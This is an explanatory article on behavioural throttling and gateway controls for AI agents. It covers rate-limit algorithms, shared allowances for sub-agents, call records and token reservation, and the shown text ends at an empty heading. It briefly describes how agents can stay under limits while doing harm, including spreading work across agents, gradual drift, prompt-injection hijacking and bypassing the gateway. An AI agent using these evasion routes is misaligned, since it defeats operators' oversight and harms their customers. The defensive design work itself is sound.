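# Behavioural throttling for AI agents: limiting harmful activity that stays within request limits

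## What request limits count and what they miss

Behavioural throttling means slowing, narrowing or stopping an AI agent because of what it does, what it costs or whom it acts with, as well as how often it calls a service. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as querying a database, reading a file or sending an email. Behavioural throttling extends rate limiting, an older and simpler control that caps how many requests one client may send in a given period. Operators of websites and online services use such caps against password guessing and floods of traffic. "Throttling" on its own is another name for rate limiting, as Akamai's *What Is Rate Limiting?* explains.

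The longer phrase seems to come from practitioners rather than from research. John R. Black III, a security specialist with a background in telecommunications, made "Rate Limiting and Behavioral Throttling" the fourth of eleven controls in a book on systems of many agents. An excerpt, *Why Rate Limiting Still Matters in AI-to-AI Systems*, argues that even an agent with a valid identity and a permitted role can do damage if nothing bounds its behaviour over time. Black's post *Beyond Simple Rate Limiting* lists three ways to do harm without breaking a request limit: spread the work over many agents, change behaviour gradually, or send a few very resource-intensive queries. The list is useful, but the post offers only weak evidence that throttling works. Black says behavioural throttling on a cryptocurrency trading platform with 200 agents prevented 15 security incidents in a year and $50 million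 in potential losses. The post does not name the platform, give any data, or explain how the prevented incidents were counted.

### How an agent produces traffic

An agent works in a loop. A user sets a task, and a program sends it to the language model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is one action such as a database query. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. A run is everything the agent does for one task, including the work of any sub-agents it starts.

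Runs vary a great deal in length. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. The average run made 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median run made two tool calls, and one run in a hundred made 113 or more.

The calls also bunch together, because nobody has to read, think and type between them. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives a median gap near zero between an agent's requests in its loop, against 2 to 5 seconds for people. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 11.7 million model requests on a large commercial agent platform. It reports a median of 8.3 seconds between the starts of consecutive calls in a loop, including the time the model takes to answer. The median gap between user tasks in the same session was 82 seconds, and one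 gap in a hundred was longer than eight hours. Agent traffic therefore comes in bursts of calls separated by gaps of unpredictable length.

Single requests vary as widely as runs do. Providers bill for model input and output in model tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program resends the accumulated text at every step, so inputs are much longer than outputs. Zheng and colleagues found medians of 70,026 tokens for input and 188 for output. Providers cache much of the repeated text and charge about a tenth of the normal input price for it. There is so much of it that it still made up 59.5% of the total cost in the records of Zhu and colleagues, against 29.2% for uncached input. Uncached input varies most from step to step. In Claude Code, its median was 857 tokens and its 99th percentile was 232,206, about 270 times as many. Tools add further variation. Chang, Zhou and colleagues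 (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found that tasks sent to the same component could differ 32-fold in the time they took.

### Three ways to count requests

A request limit caps the number of requests in a period, regardless of what each one does or how many resources it uses. Engineers usually implement it as a fixed window, a sliding window or a token bucket, and the choice matters most for bursty clients such as agents.

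A fixed-window limit counts each client's requests and resets the count at regular times, such as the start of each minute. Suppose the limit is 100 requests a minute and a client sends 100 requests at 59.8 seconds. The count resets at 60 seconds, so another 100 requests at 60.2 seconds also pass. The service has then received 200 requests in 0.4 seconds from a client that stayed within the limit. A client can't get more than double the limit through in any 60 seconds, because that period can overlap at most two windows. The method is still common because it is simple and uses few resources, according to Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting*.

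A sliding window covers the 60 seconds before each request. The exact version stores the time of every request. At 60.2 seconds, the window reaches back to 0.2 seconds and contains 100 requests, so the limiter refuses the whole second burst. Storing all those times takes a lot of memory. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes the shortcut that the internet company Cloudflare adopted. The shortcut stores only the counts for the current and previous minutes. It multiplies the previous count by the share of that minute still within the last 60 seconds, then adds the current count. With 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one, the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under a limit of 50. In a check on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the shortcut wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of them.

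That result comes from Cloudflare's web traffic, and the estimate assumes that the client spread its earlier requests evenly over the minute, which agents often don't do. If a client sent 100 requests at 59.8 seconds, the estimate at 90 seconds is 50, so 50 more can pass, bringing the true total for the last minute to 150. By 119 seconds, the true total can be close to 200.

The token bucket works with permits, which engineers confusingly call tokens; they have nothing to do with model tokens. A bucket holds at most *b* permits and refills at a steady rate of *r* permits a second. Every request takes one permit, and a request that finds the bucket empty must wait or fail. In any period of *T* seconds a client can therefore send at most

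*b* + *rT*

requests, because the bucket holds no more than *b* permits at the start and gains no more than *rT* on the way. Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, wrote the same bound into an internet standard for data traffic. With a capacity of 100 and a refill of 100 a minute, the burst at 59.8 seconds empties the bucket. Only two-thirds of a permit has come back by 60.2 seconds, so nothing passes.

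By the same formula, a bucket with a limit of "100 a minute" can allow 100 + 100 = 200 requests over a full minute. An operator who wants no more than 100 in any minute has to choose lower settings, such as a capacity of 20 and a refill of 80 a minute, which allow only smaller bursts. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* page for companies that call its models, the service uses a token bucket and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second.

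| Limiter set to 100 a minute | What it stores for each client | Requests that pass at 60.2 s | Most requests in any 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One counter | 100 | 200 |
| Sliding window, exact | The time of every request | 0 | 100 |
| Sliding window, estimated | Two counters | 0 or 1 | Just under 200 |
| Token bucket, capacity 100 | Permits left and time of last refill | 0 | 200 |

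### Harm inside the limit

A better algorithm fixes only the timing fault. To illustrate, suppose a company uses 50 agents to process invoices for other businesses, with one agent for a small customer and several for a large one. An agent reads an invoice, looks up the matching order in a database and compares the amounts. It then posts the invoice for payment or emails the supplier with a question. A token bucket with a capacity of 10 limits each agent to 60 requests a minute, counting both model calls and tool calls.

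If all 50 agents work at full speed, the company's systems receive 3,000 requests a minute and no agent is over its limit. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* states that *N* clients that each keep to a rate *r* and a capacity *b* can together reach a rate of *Nr* and a burst of *Nb*. Suppose someone sets the agents to copy a database of 180,000 supplier records, one record per request. A single agent would need 50 hours, long enough for somebody to notice, but fifty agents need only one. Halving each agent's limit would extend the copying to just two hours and slow every legitimate job as well. Monitoring the total wouldn't identify the copying either, because 50 agents processing month-end invoices can also make 3,000 requests a minute. The copying differs because the agents share one job, which separate counters for each agent don't record.

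Request limits also miss gradual change. Suppose an agent makes a steady 40 requests a minute all spring. In the first week, 2% of its tool calls read suppliers' bank details. That share grows by two percentage points a week and reaches 26% twelve weeks later. The request rate has not changed, and no week looks very different from the one before. Black describes an attacker doing this deliberately, shifting an agent's requests over weeks until unauthorised access looks normal. A gradual move away from an agent's baseline, the recorded description of its normal behaviour, is usually called drift, whatever the cause.

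Request limits also ignore the size of each request. A request with 2,000 model tokens and one with 800,000 each take one permit from the bucket, although the larger one uses 400 times the tokens. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* offers 900,000-token requests at the same price per token as 9,000-token ones. At $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the small request costs 1.6 cents and the large one $6.40. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that some agent tasks become large by taking many turns, while others build up a very long text in few turns. The second kind adds little to a request count.

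Model providers have partly dealt with this by capping tokens as well as requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists six separate caps at OpenAI, which refuses requests that exceed any one of them. Anthropic's largest standard limits for its Claude Fable 5 models are 13,000 requests and 4 million uncached input tokens a minute, so five of the large requests would use up the minute's tokens but only 5 of its 13,000 requests. By default, however, the cap applies to the customer's whole organisation, so one invoice agent could exhaust it and halt the other 49. A token cap also doesn't protect the company's own database, where a badly written query may take many times the work of a normal one. The usual remedy is to count each request against the limit according to the resources it uses.

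### One signal, several causes

None of these patterns proves an attack. The rise in reads of bank details could have at least four explanations, and the request log might look much the same under each.

The agent may be stuck in a faulty loop. If a database change makes some lookups come back empty, the agent may retry them, and its reads grow as the change reaches more suppliers. In a book excerpt, Black warns of the extreme case, a logic error that produces thousands of identical requests within seconds. Or someone may have hijacked the agent, commonly through prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides text in material the agent will read, such as an invoice, and the model follows it as an instruction. The security company Snyk lists tampering with the software an agent depends on as another route.

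A dishonest customer can have an agent collect bank details for a fraud without hijacking it, because the customer is an authorised user. Or the company may simply have given the agent new work, such as checking the accounts of new suppliers. Repetition is a poor way to tell these cases apart, since a lot of legitimate agent work is repetitive. Among the recurring automatic tasks that Zheng and colleagues could group, 88.3% belonged to groups that typically started again within half an hour.

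Costs are just as ambiguous. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that when a coding agent tries the same problem several times, the most expensive run generally uses twice as many tokens as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a 30-fold difference between two identical runs of one prompt. In that paper's own experiments, replacing a full task description with a short, plain one raised token use by 29.7%. A run that costs twice as much as yesterday's is therefore weak evidence of anything. But the right response depends on the cause. A looping agent needs a repair, a hijacked one has to lose its access, a dishonest customer may have to lose the account, and new work calls for a new limit.

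Anyone building a detector for such patterns should expect it to miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the invoice company has 10,000 runs a day, of which 20 are harmful, and its detector flags 15 of those along with 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is about 1%, but 100 of the 115 flags that staff review that day are false alarms.

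The request limit does badly on both measures. Its recall is zero against the agents that copied the supplier database, because none of them exceeded 60 requests a minute. It also blocks legitimate bursts. Zuplo, which sells software for managing such traffic, describes agents that chain 50 calls in ten seconds and then make none for an hour. At the invoice company, the bucket would let 20 of those calls through and refuse 30. Raising its capacity to 50 would admit the whole burst, but would also let the 50 agents send 2,500 requests at once.

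## Deciding whom to limit and what to record

The invoice company gave each agent its own token bucket, so 50 agents working on one job had 50 allowances. It could instead have counted calls by network address, API key, run, customer, or group of accounts that seem to act together. This choice determines which calls count toward the same limit.

### Six units and how they fail

Operators often count requests by network address to stop floods of anonymous traffic, because every request has an address even before anyone logs in. But thousands of people in an office or on a mobile network can share one address, as can the users of an agent service. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank spots one client guessing passwords, it can only ban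 Ezra, which locks out the other three. Counting by address also fails to limit anyone who rents servers in several places, because each address gets a fresh allowance.

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. It ties the request to an account and a bill, and most services already issue one. However, a key doesn't prove who is using it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that anyone who gets a copy can use it, and that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. Sharing a key can also cause problems when everyone using it is honest. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 11 coding agents on one key, in which three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 model tokens each. It also reports a simulation of ten agents sharing a limit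 of 50 requests a minute. All ten failed without coordination, and one failed when a scheduler queued and retried their requests. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so agents with good retry code would probably do better.

A separate limit for each agent contains faults, because a looping agent uses up only its own allowance. This requires a reliable way to identify agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent have exactly one identifier, backed by a cryptographic key that the agent can prove it holds. It is less clear what counts as one agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers at a November standards meeting were still discussing the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running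 copy of it. All 50 invoice agents share one allowance if the identifier belongs to the software, but each new copy gets its own allowance if the identifier belongs to the copy.

The run matches what a user asked for more closely, and an operator can compare its cost with that of similar tasks. But a user can get around a per-run limit by splitting a job. Someone who copied the 180,000 supplier records in 1,800 runs of 100 records each would appear to have set 1,800 small tasks.

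Counting by principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agents act, closes that gap. If one customer had ordered the copying, the customer's counter would show 180,000 reads, instead of 3,600 on each of 50 separate agent counters. But one faulty agent can then use up the allowance of all the others, as with the organisation-wide token caps described earlier.

The other weakness is that new accounts are cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that sent its models over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* covers a later alleged campaign of 28.8 million interactions through roughly 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 interactions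 per account per day, no more than an ordinary customer might send. An account may even come with free credit. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller of model access that attributed its low prices to "bonus credits" from buying accounts. In July 2026, Amazon was offering $100 of cloud credit, with another $100 for completing certain account activity.

Only a limit on a group of linked accounts would have counted those 28.8 million interactions together. But the operator usually has to infer which accounts are linked, and a mistake makes honest customers share an allowance with strangers. If the operator can't link the accounts at all, what it can detect is provably limited.

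Each unit fails differently, so an operator can count the same call against several limits and refuse it once any of them is reached. The invoice company might count by agent, run and customer at once.

### Why sub-agents must share their parent's allowance

Suppose an invoice agent receives a large month-end batch and starts 20 sub-agents to process it. If each agent is limited to 60 requests a minute, the sub-agents can send 1,200 a minute while the parent waits. That is 20 times the run's original allowance, although nobody decided to raise it. If each sub-agent may start 20 of its own, those 400 agents can send 24,000 a minute. A cap on the number of agents, which Agyemang and colleagues include in their scheduler, limits this growth, but the run can still multiply its allowance until it reaches the cap.

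The remedy is to make every sub-agent spend from its parent's allowance. If a run may send *A* requests a minute, the parent sends *x*₀ and its *n* sub-agents send *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the operator enforces

*x*₀ + *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ *A*

for any *n*. Starting more agents may still help the run finish sooner, but it no longer buys a larger allowance.

The operator then has to decide how the 20 sub-agents divide the 60 requests a minute. Equal shares give each sub-agent three a minute. Suppose 15 of them need two requests each and the other five need 30 each. The five large jobs would take ten minutes, even though the full limit would cover all 180 requests in three. A common pool avoids this delay because the large jobs can use the requests the others don't need. But one sub-agent stuck in a loop could then take most of the pool and leave too little for the rest.

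A shared pool with a ceiling for each sub-agent handles both problems. With a ceiling of 12 requests a minute, the batch above still finishes in three minutes, and a looping sub-agent can take at most a fifth of the pool. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler similarly gives each agent a ceiling on model tokens from a global pool. It warns the agent at 85% of the ceiling, and at 100% it saves the agent's work and stops it.

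Restarts need the same treatment, or an agent that has used up its share could get another by failing and retrying. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), Chen, Lyu and colleagues give each subtask its token allowance only once. A retry or a changed identity adds no tokens, and the agent can't create extra subtasks with their own allowances. Interrupted work can resume only by using tokens from a separate pool that the whole run shares and that never refills.

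### The gateway and the call record

To apply these rules, the operator needs to see every call, so it routes all of an agent's model and tool calls through a gateway. When a customer submits a batch, the gateway opens a run and issues the agent a short-lived credential tied to that run. For each call, the gateway checks the credential, identifies the agent, run and customer, and reads their counters. For a model call, it also reserves tokens, because the length of the answer isn't known yet. If every counter has room, the gateway forwards the call using a key that the agent never holds. It then records the result, updates the counters and returns the answer. Each new sub-agent gets its own credential, with the same run and its parent's identifier.

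The gateway has to fill in the run and parent itself. If a hijacked agent could report its own run, it could report a new one whenever its allowance ran out.

Here is a possible record of one call, in which a sub-agent looks up a supplier's bank account:

| Field | Sample value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Start time | 2 December 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | Puts calls in order |
| Principal | customer-0417 | Adds up all of a customer's agents and runs |
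| Agent and version | invoice-agent 3.2, sub-agent 7 | Shows whether behaviour changed with an update |
| Run | run-88213 | Charges the call to the run's allowance |
| Parent | invoice-agent 3.2, main agent | Traces who started the sub-agent |
| Tool | Supplier database, read | Separates reading from paying or emailing |
| Argument type | One supplier number | Separates a single lookup from a bulk query |
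| Data touched | Bank details, 1 record | Measures sensitive reads over time |
| Model tokens in and out | 71,400 and 190 | Gives the cost of the step |
| Time taken | 0.4 seconds | Helps find queries that strain the database |
| Result | Completed | Reveals repeated errors and refusals |

A database read uses no model tokens itself, so the sample shows the tokens used by the model call that requested it. Refused calls need records too, because a series of refusals may be the first sign of a faulty or hijacked agent.

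An audit log designed only for accountability would leave out some measures of resource use. Kasselman and colleagues list a minimum that includes the agent, the user, the tool, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, the time, and an identifier connecting related calls. Investigators could use these records to establish who did what. But the list omits token counts, duration and amount of data, so an operator who kept only the minimum would miss the few requests that use very large amounts of resources, which request limits also miss.

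Passing every call through one gateway adds little delay. Agyemang and colleagues measured under 3 milliseconds per request with models running locally. The larger drawback is that if the gateway fails, the operator must either stop all its agents or let them work unrecorded.

### Standards in late 2026

Companies can already give agents separate identities, but standards written for agents are still drafts. NIST names two technologies that businesses can use now, SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0. SPIFFE gives each running program an identifier and a short-lived credential. OAuth 2.0 lets a user authorise a program to use an account without handing over the password. Kasselman and colleagues combine the two. In their design, an OAuth access token identifies the agent in one field and the user in another, so a gateway could read both.

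The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. By September 2026, its working group on the identity of running software had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version. An adopted draft is a starting point for the group, so the text may still change a lot. A related credential format was already in the group's final round of comments in July, according to IETF meeting notes.

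How to handle delegation is less settled. Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated to whom. Another draft, IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), covers sub-agents that call tools or agents at other companies. A shared allowance doesn't work in that case, because the first company's gateway can't count calls inside the second.

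NIST is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The center's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI"), still has a request for comments and lists a draft project description as a later step.

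Use of the existing tools is patchy. IAMDevBox, a technical blog, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis covers published code, so the shares may differ among the servers that companies run. There is even less to rely on when one company's agent uses another company's service. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes how Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because it didn't identify itself. Amazon asks agents in its terms to send a line of text with their requests, which any program could copy or leave out.

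Standards for the call records are also unfinished, although products already use them. The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines common names and formats for telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation. Its page for agent records, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has the status "Development". According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by August 21. According to Honeycomb's documentation, Claude Code already fills in many of the fields, including the conversation, model and tool. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* presents a gateway, in public preview, that writes an OpenTelemetry record for every model and tool call passing through it.

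An operator who adopts the conventions now should expect to translate some field names. OpenTelemetry advises existing tools not to switch to newer versions by default, so two agent frameworks may use different names for the same field. Adding a new framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of that work.

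### What recording costs

A log of agent calls can reveal more than a browsing history does, because it may include the user's purpose. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The invoice company's log would also be sensitive, because full arguments and results would put the suppliers, prices and bank accounts of competing customers in one place.

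Recording the type of an argument instead of its value avoids much of this. If the operator needs to know whether two calls concerned the same supplier, it can store a hash, a scrambled code computed from the supplier number. A plain hash gives little protection here, since anyone with the log could hash all 180,000 supplier numbers and look for matches. The operator should compute the hash with a secret key and store the key away from the log.

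How long to keep records is harder to decide. The invoice agent's reads of bank details rose over twelve weeks, so a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the early weeks it needed for comparison. It could instead delete only the individual calls and keep weekly totals for each agent. Those totals would show the rise, but investigators would have few calls left to explain it.

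Privacy also conflicts with finding linked accounts. Identifiers that stay the same across accounts and services make coordinated abuse easier to spot, but Flanagan warns that they would also let services follow a person from one context to another.

Verifying customers makes fraudulent accounts more expensive, but it also shuts out honest people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Others may refuse. Biometric Update cites a European survey in which only 15% of 4,050 consumers would trust AI to use their digital identity. Trusting AI with an identity is different from accepting a check when opening an account, so the figure is only a hint of how many would leave. Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity propose graduated levels of identification, so that not every user has to disclose who they are. An operator could follow this approach by giving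 each unverified account a small allowance, but to have any effect on the alleged campaign of 28.8 million interactions, the allowance would have had to be below about 26 interactions a day.

Finally, the log contains only what passes through the gateway. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that agents can't bypass their gateway. That assumption may fail in a common arrangement that NIST describes, where people run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts, with keys in local files. Such an agent may be able to call a model provider directly. The gateway may also miss what happens inside a tool. For example, if an agent runs a script that sends 500 database queries, the gateway may record one tool call.

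The operator can reduce the gap by keeping all the keys in the gateway and setting the database to accept connections only from there. It can also compare the gateway's log with counts kept elsewhere, such as the database's log or the model provider's bill. If the database recorded 12,000 reads in a day and the gateway recorded only 11,400, then 600 reads bypassed the gateway.

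## Charging each request for what it uses

The gateway already records the model tokens, time and data each call uses, so it can reduce an allowance by an amount that depends on that use, instead of by one for every call.

### A weighted charge

To add tokens, seconds and dollars together, the operator needs a common unit. A convenient one is the cost of one new input token, meaning a token that the provider hasn't cached. Each resource then gets a weight that converts it into that unit, and the charge for a call is

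*c* = *w*₁*I* + *w*₂*K* + *w*₃*O* + *w*₄*T* + *w*₅*M* + *w*₆*P*

| Symbol | Resource | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | New input tokens | 1 |
| *K* | Input tokens read from a cache | 0.1 |
| *O* | Output tokens, including reasoning | 5 |
| *T* | Seconds of tool time | 100 |
| *M* | Memory a tool holds, in gigabyte-seconds | 10 |
| *P* | Dollars paid to outside services | 125,000 |

The cache weight matches the usual discount, and the dollar weight follows from a price of $8 per million input tokens. The other weights are only illustrations.

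Suppose an invoice agent makes a model call with 3,400 new input tokens, 68,000 cached ones and 190 output tokens. With these weights, the charge is 3,400 + 6,800 + 950 = 11,150 units, or about 9 cents. The charge for a 0.4-second supplier lookup is 40 units. For a badly written query that runs for 90 seconds and holds 8 gigabytes of memory, it is 16,200 units, and for a 50-cent credit check from an outside company, it is 62,500.

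A gateway can easily undercharge for reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer sees only a summary of them or nothing. Providers still bill the tokens in these steps at the output rate, according to the engineering blog TianPan.co (2026), so an answer with 500 visible tokens can be billed as 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. A gateway that counted only the visible answer would record as little as a sixth of the real output. Gateways should instead use the token counts that the provider returns with each answer.

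Weights based on price protect the company's budget, but they may still let an agent overload its database. An agent with 1,000,000 units could use them all on 10,000 seconds of database time, which is cheap but in short supply. The operator therefore needs a limit on each scarce resource as well as the combined charge. Chen and colleagues track only model tokens in their main ledger and use other counters to limit the number of tool calls, their duration and the size of their results. Large tool results still add to the ledger's token count, because their text becomes input to the next model call.

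Websites faced a similar problem with GraphQL, a query language that lets a client ask for nested data in one request. A request for 100 orders with 100 lines each returns 10,000 order lines. The code-hosting site GitHub and the e-commerce platform Shopify responded by charging each query a number of points against the client's allowance. Shopify estimates the number from the query, deducts it in advance and refunds the difference if the query uses fewer. Estimating is harder for a model call, because the length of the answer is hard to predict from the request.

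### Adapting the token bucket

A token bucket needs only a small change to handle weighted charges. The bucket now holds up to *B* units and gains *R* units a second. A call with charge *c* passes if the bucket holds at least *c* units, and the gateway removes that many. If the bucket held *L* units after the last call, *t* seconds ago, it now holds

min(*B*, *L* + *Rt*)

units. In any period of *T* seconds, an agent can therefore spend at most *B* + *RT* units, by the same argument as for requests. With a capacity of 300,000 and a refill of 100,000 a minute, the most it can spend in a minute is 400,000. That is enough for 35 of the model calls above or six credit checks.

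The capacity also limits the size of a single call. A request with 800,000 new input tokens would never get through this bucket, however long the agent waited. If the company raised the capacity to 800,000 to allow it, an agent could also send 71 ordinary model calls at once. Giving rare large jobs their own allowance avoids this.

### Reserving for an answer of unknown length

The gateway has to allow or block a call before the full charge is known. It can count the input, but a model writes its answer one token at a time until it produces an end marker. Even an ordinary-looking request can lead to a very long answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that make AI systems slow or expensive, cites a report of one innocuous-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

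The gateway can deal with this by setting aside the most a call could use and returning what it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues compute this maximum, which they call a quote, as

*q* = input tokens + safety margin + output cap

The input includes everything sent to the model, such as instructions, tool descriptions and earlier conversation. The margin covers small errors in counting it. The output cap is a limit that the model provider enforces, so the answer can't exceed it. Each call then goes through four steps:

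1. **Reserve.** The gateway subtracts the quote from the allowance and saves a record of the reservation. It checks the balance and subtracts in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two calls with quotes of 20,000 tokens could both see a balance of 30,000 and both pass.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is sending the call, then sends it. If the connection breaks and the gateway can't tell what happened, it keeps the reservation in place until it finds out. It doesn't simply send the call again.
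3. **Settle.** The gateway charges the tokens that the provider reports, even if the call failed, and returns the rest of the reservation.
4. **Release.** The gateway checks the result and any side effects before giving the result to the agent. It can hold back a suspect result and still charge for it.

Suppose a run has 100,000 tokens and makes a call with 4,000 tokens of input and an output cap of 16,000. The gateway reserves 20,000, not counting the safety margin. The answer takes 1,000 tokens, so the gateway charges 5,000 and returns 15,000.

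| Moment | Settled | Reserved | Unspent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| After reserving | 0 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| After settling | 5,000 | 0 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The total stays the same because the gateway only moves tokens between columns. Chen and colleagues write this as a ledger equation:

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*ₙ + *A*ₒ + *A*ᵣ

Here *H* is the token cap for the whole run, *S* is what the run has spent and *P* is what the gateway has reserved for calls whose token use it hasn't yet confirmed. The remaining terms are unspent tokens. *A*ₙ is assigned to subtasks that have started, *A*ₒ is unassigned, and *A*ᵣ is for recovering interrupted work. The gateway refuses any reservation that the relevant unspent balance can't cover, so none of these terms can fall below zero. Spending therefore can't exceed the cap (*S* ≤ *H*).

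The guarantee depends on each call costing no more than its quote. If the provider reports a higher cost, Chen and colleagues' gateway stops the run and records a fault, but by then the run may already be over its cap.

The reservation also has to use the same weights as the final charge. Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several companies, doesn't always do this. According to Amazon's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service first deducts the input plus the output cap from the customer's quota. At the end, it multiplies the output by a "burndown rate" that depends on the model. With a rate of 5, the call above would reserve 20,000 tokens and settle at 9,000. If the answer reached the cap, the call would settle at 84,000, more than four times the reservation. Bedrock adjusts the deduction while the model writes, but by then it may have admitted other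 calls that the quota can't cover. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to reserve 4,000 + 5 × 16,000 = 84,000 tokens from the start.

### Caps, predictions and charging afterwards

Reserving the full cap ties up allowance that most calls never use. The run with 100,000 tokens can have only five such calls in progress at once, even if they use just 25,000 tokens between them. The waste is worse when nobody sets a cap. AWS re:Post, a site where AWS customers and staff answer questions, gives the example of a Claude Sonnet request with 1,000 input tokens. The service added the model's maximum output of 64,000 and reserved 65,000 tokens for an answer that took 100, so a customer can hit the limit while using very little of the quota.

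A lower cap reserves fewer tokens per call but cuts off more answers. With a cap of 2,000, the run could have 16 calls in progress, but an answer that needs 2,500 tokens would stop partway, perhaps in the middle of a tool call that the program then can't carry out. The run would have used 6,000 tokens on the unusable answer, and the retry would use the input tokens again. Reasoning makes cut-offs more likely because, as TianPan.co explains, Claude's hard cap covers reasoning and visible text together. A model could use the whole cap on reasoning and return no answer.

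Some services also cut off answers when a shared quota runs out. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a newer Bedrock endpoint with separate quotas for input and output. If the output quota for the minute runs out while a model is writing, the answer stops partway. A sub-agent writing a short answer could therefore be cut off because other sub-agents wrote long ones.

Instead of reserving the cap, the gateway can reserve the output length it expects, based on earlier calls of the same kind. Suppose 98% of answers to a routine supplier question take no more than 1,200 tokens. Reserving 1,200 for output ties up 5,200 tokens in total, about a quarter as much as the cap did. Each call has a 2% chance of exceeding the reservation, so the chance that at least one of 20 independent calls does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. In practice, long answers tend to cluster, for example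 when a month-end batch contains many complicated invoices. An attacker could also choose requests that look routine but produce long answers.

Predicting a request's length is safer for choosing where to run it than for deciding whether the budget covers it. Gu and colleagues describe a system that estimates how many tokens each request will need and sends it to a suitably sized group of servers. Without these estimates, operators prepare every server for the longest requests, which wastes between four and eight times the capacity. The gateway could also reserve the predicted length and add to the reservation as the answer grows, but if the budget ran out, the gateway would have to stop the answer or let it go over.

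The simplest method is to charge each call after it finishes. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler does this by reading token counts from the provider's responses. If a response contains no counts, the scheduler assumes one token for every four characters. Charging afterwards never reserves allowance that a call doesn't use, and it never cuts off an answer. When calls come one at a time, total use can exceed the allowance by at most the amount the last call used.

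Simultaneous calls are a much bigger problem. Suppose a run has 10,000 tokens left and 20 sub-agents each start a call that will use 5,000. The gateway finds 10,000 tokens available each time and allows every call. The run uses 100,000 tokens, 90,000 more than it had. Limiting the number of calls in progress would cap the excess. Agyemang and colleagues' scheduler allows five at a time by default with Anthropic's service and ten with OpenAI's. With five calls of up to 20,000 tokens each, a run could still exceed its budget by almost 100,000.

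| Method | Set aside for the 4,000-token call | Uncovered if the answer reaches 16,000 | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the hard cap | 20,000 | 0 | Cut-off answers and idle allowance |
| Reserve a predicted 1,200 | 5,200 | 14,800 | Many unexpectedly long answers at once |
| Charge afterwards | 0 | 20,000 | Simultaneous calls that all pass the check |

If a run must not exceed its budget, the operator has to reserve the cap before each request. Charging afterwards may be good enough for an internal agent that makes one call at a time. The cap can vary by task, for example 1,000 tokens for a supplier lookup and 30,000 for a fraud report.

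### What a cap guarantees

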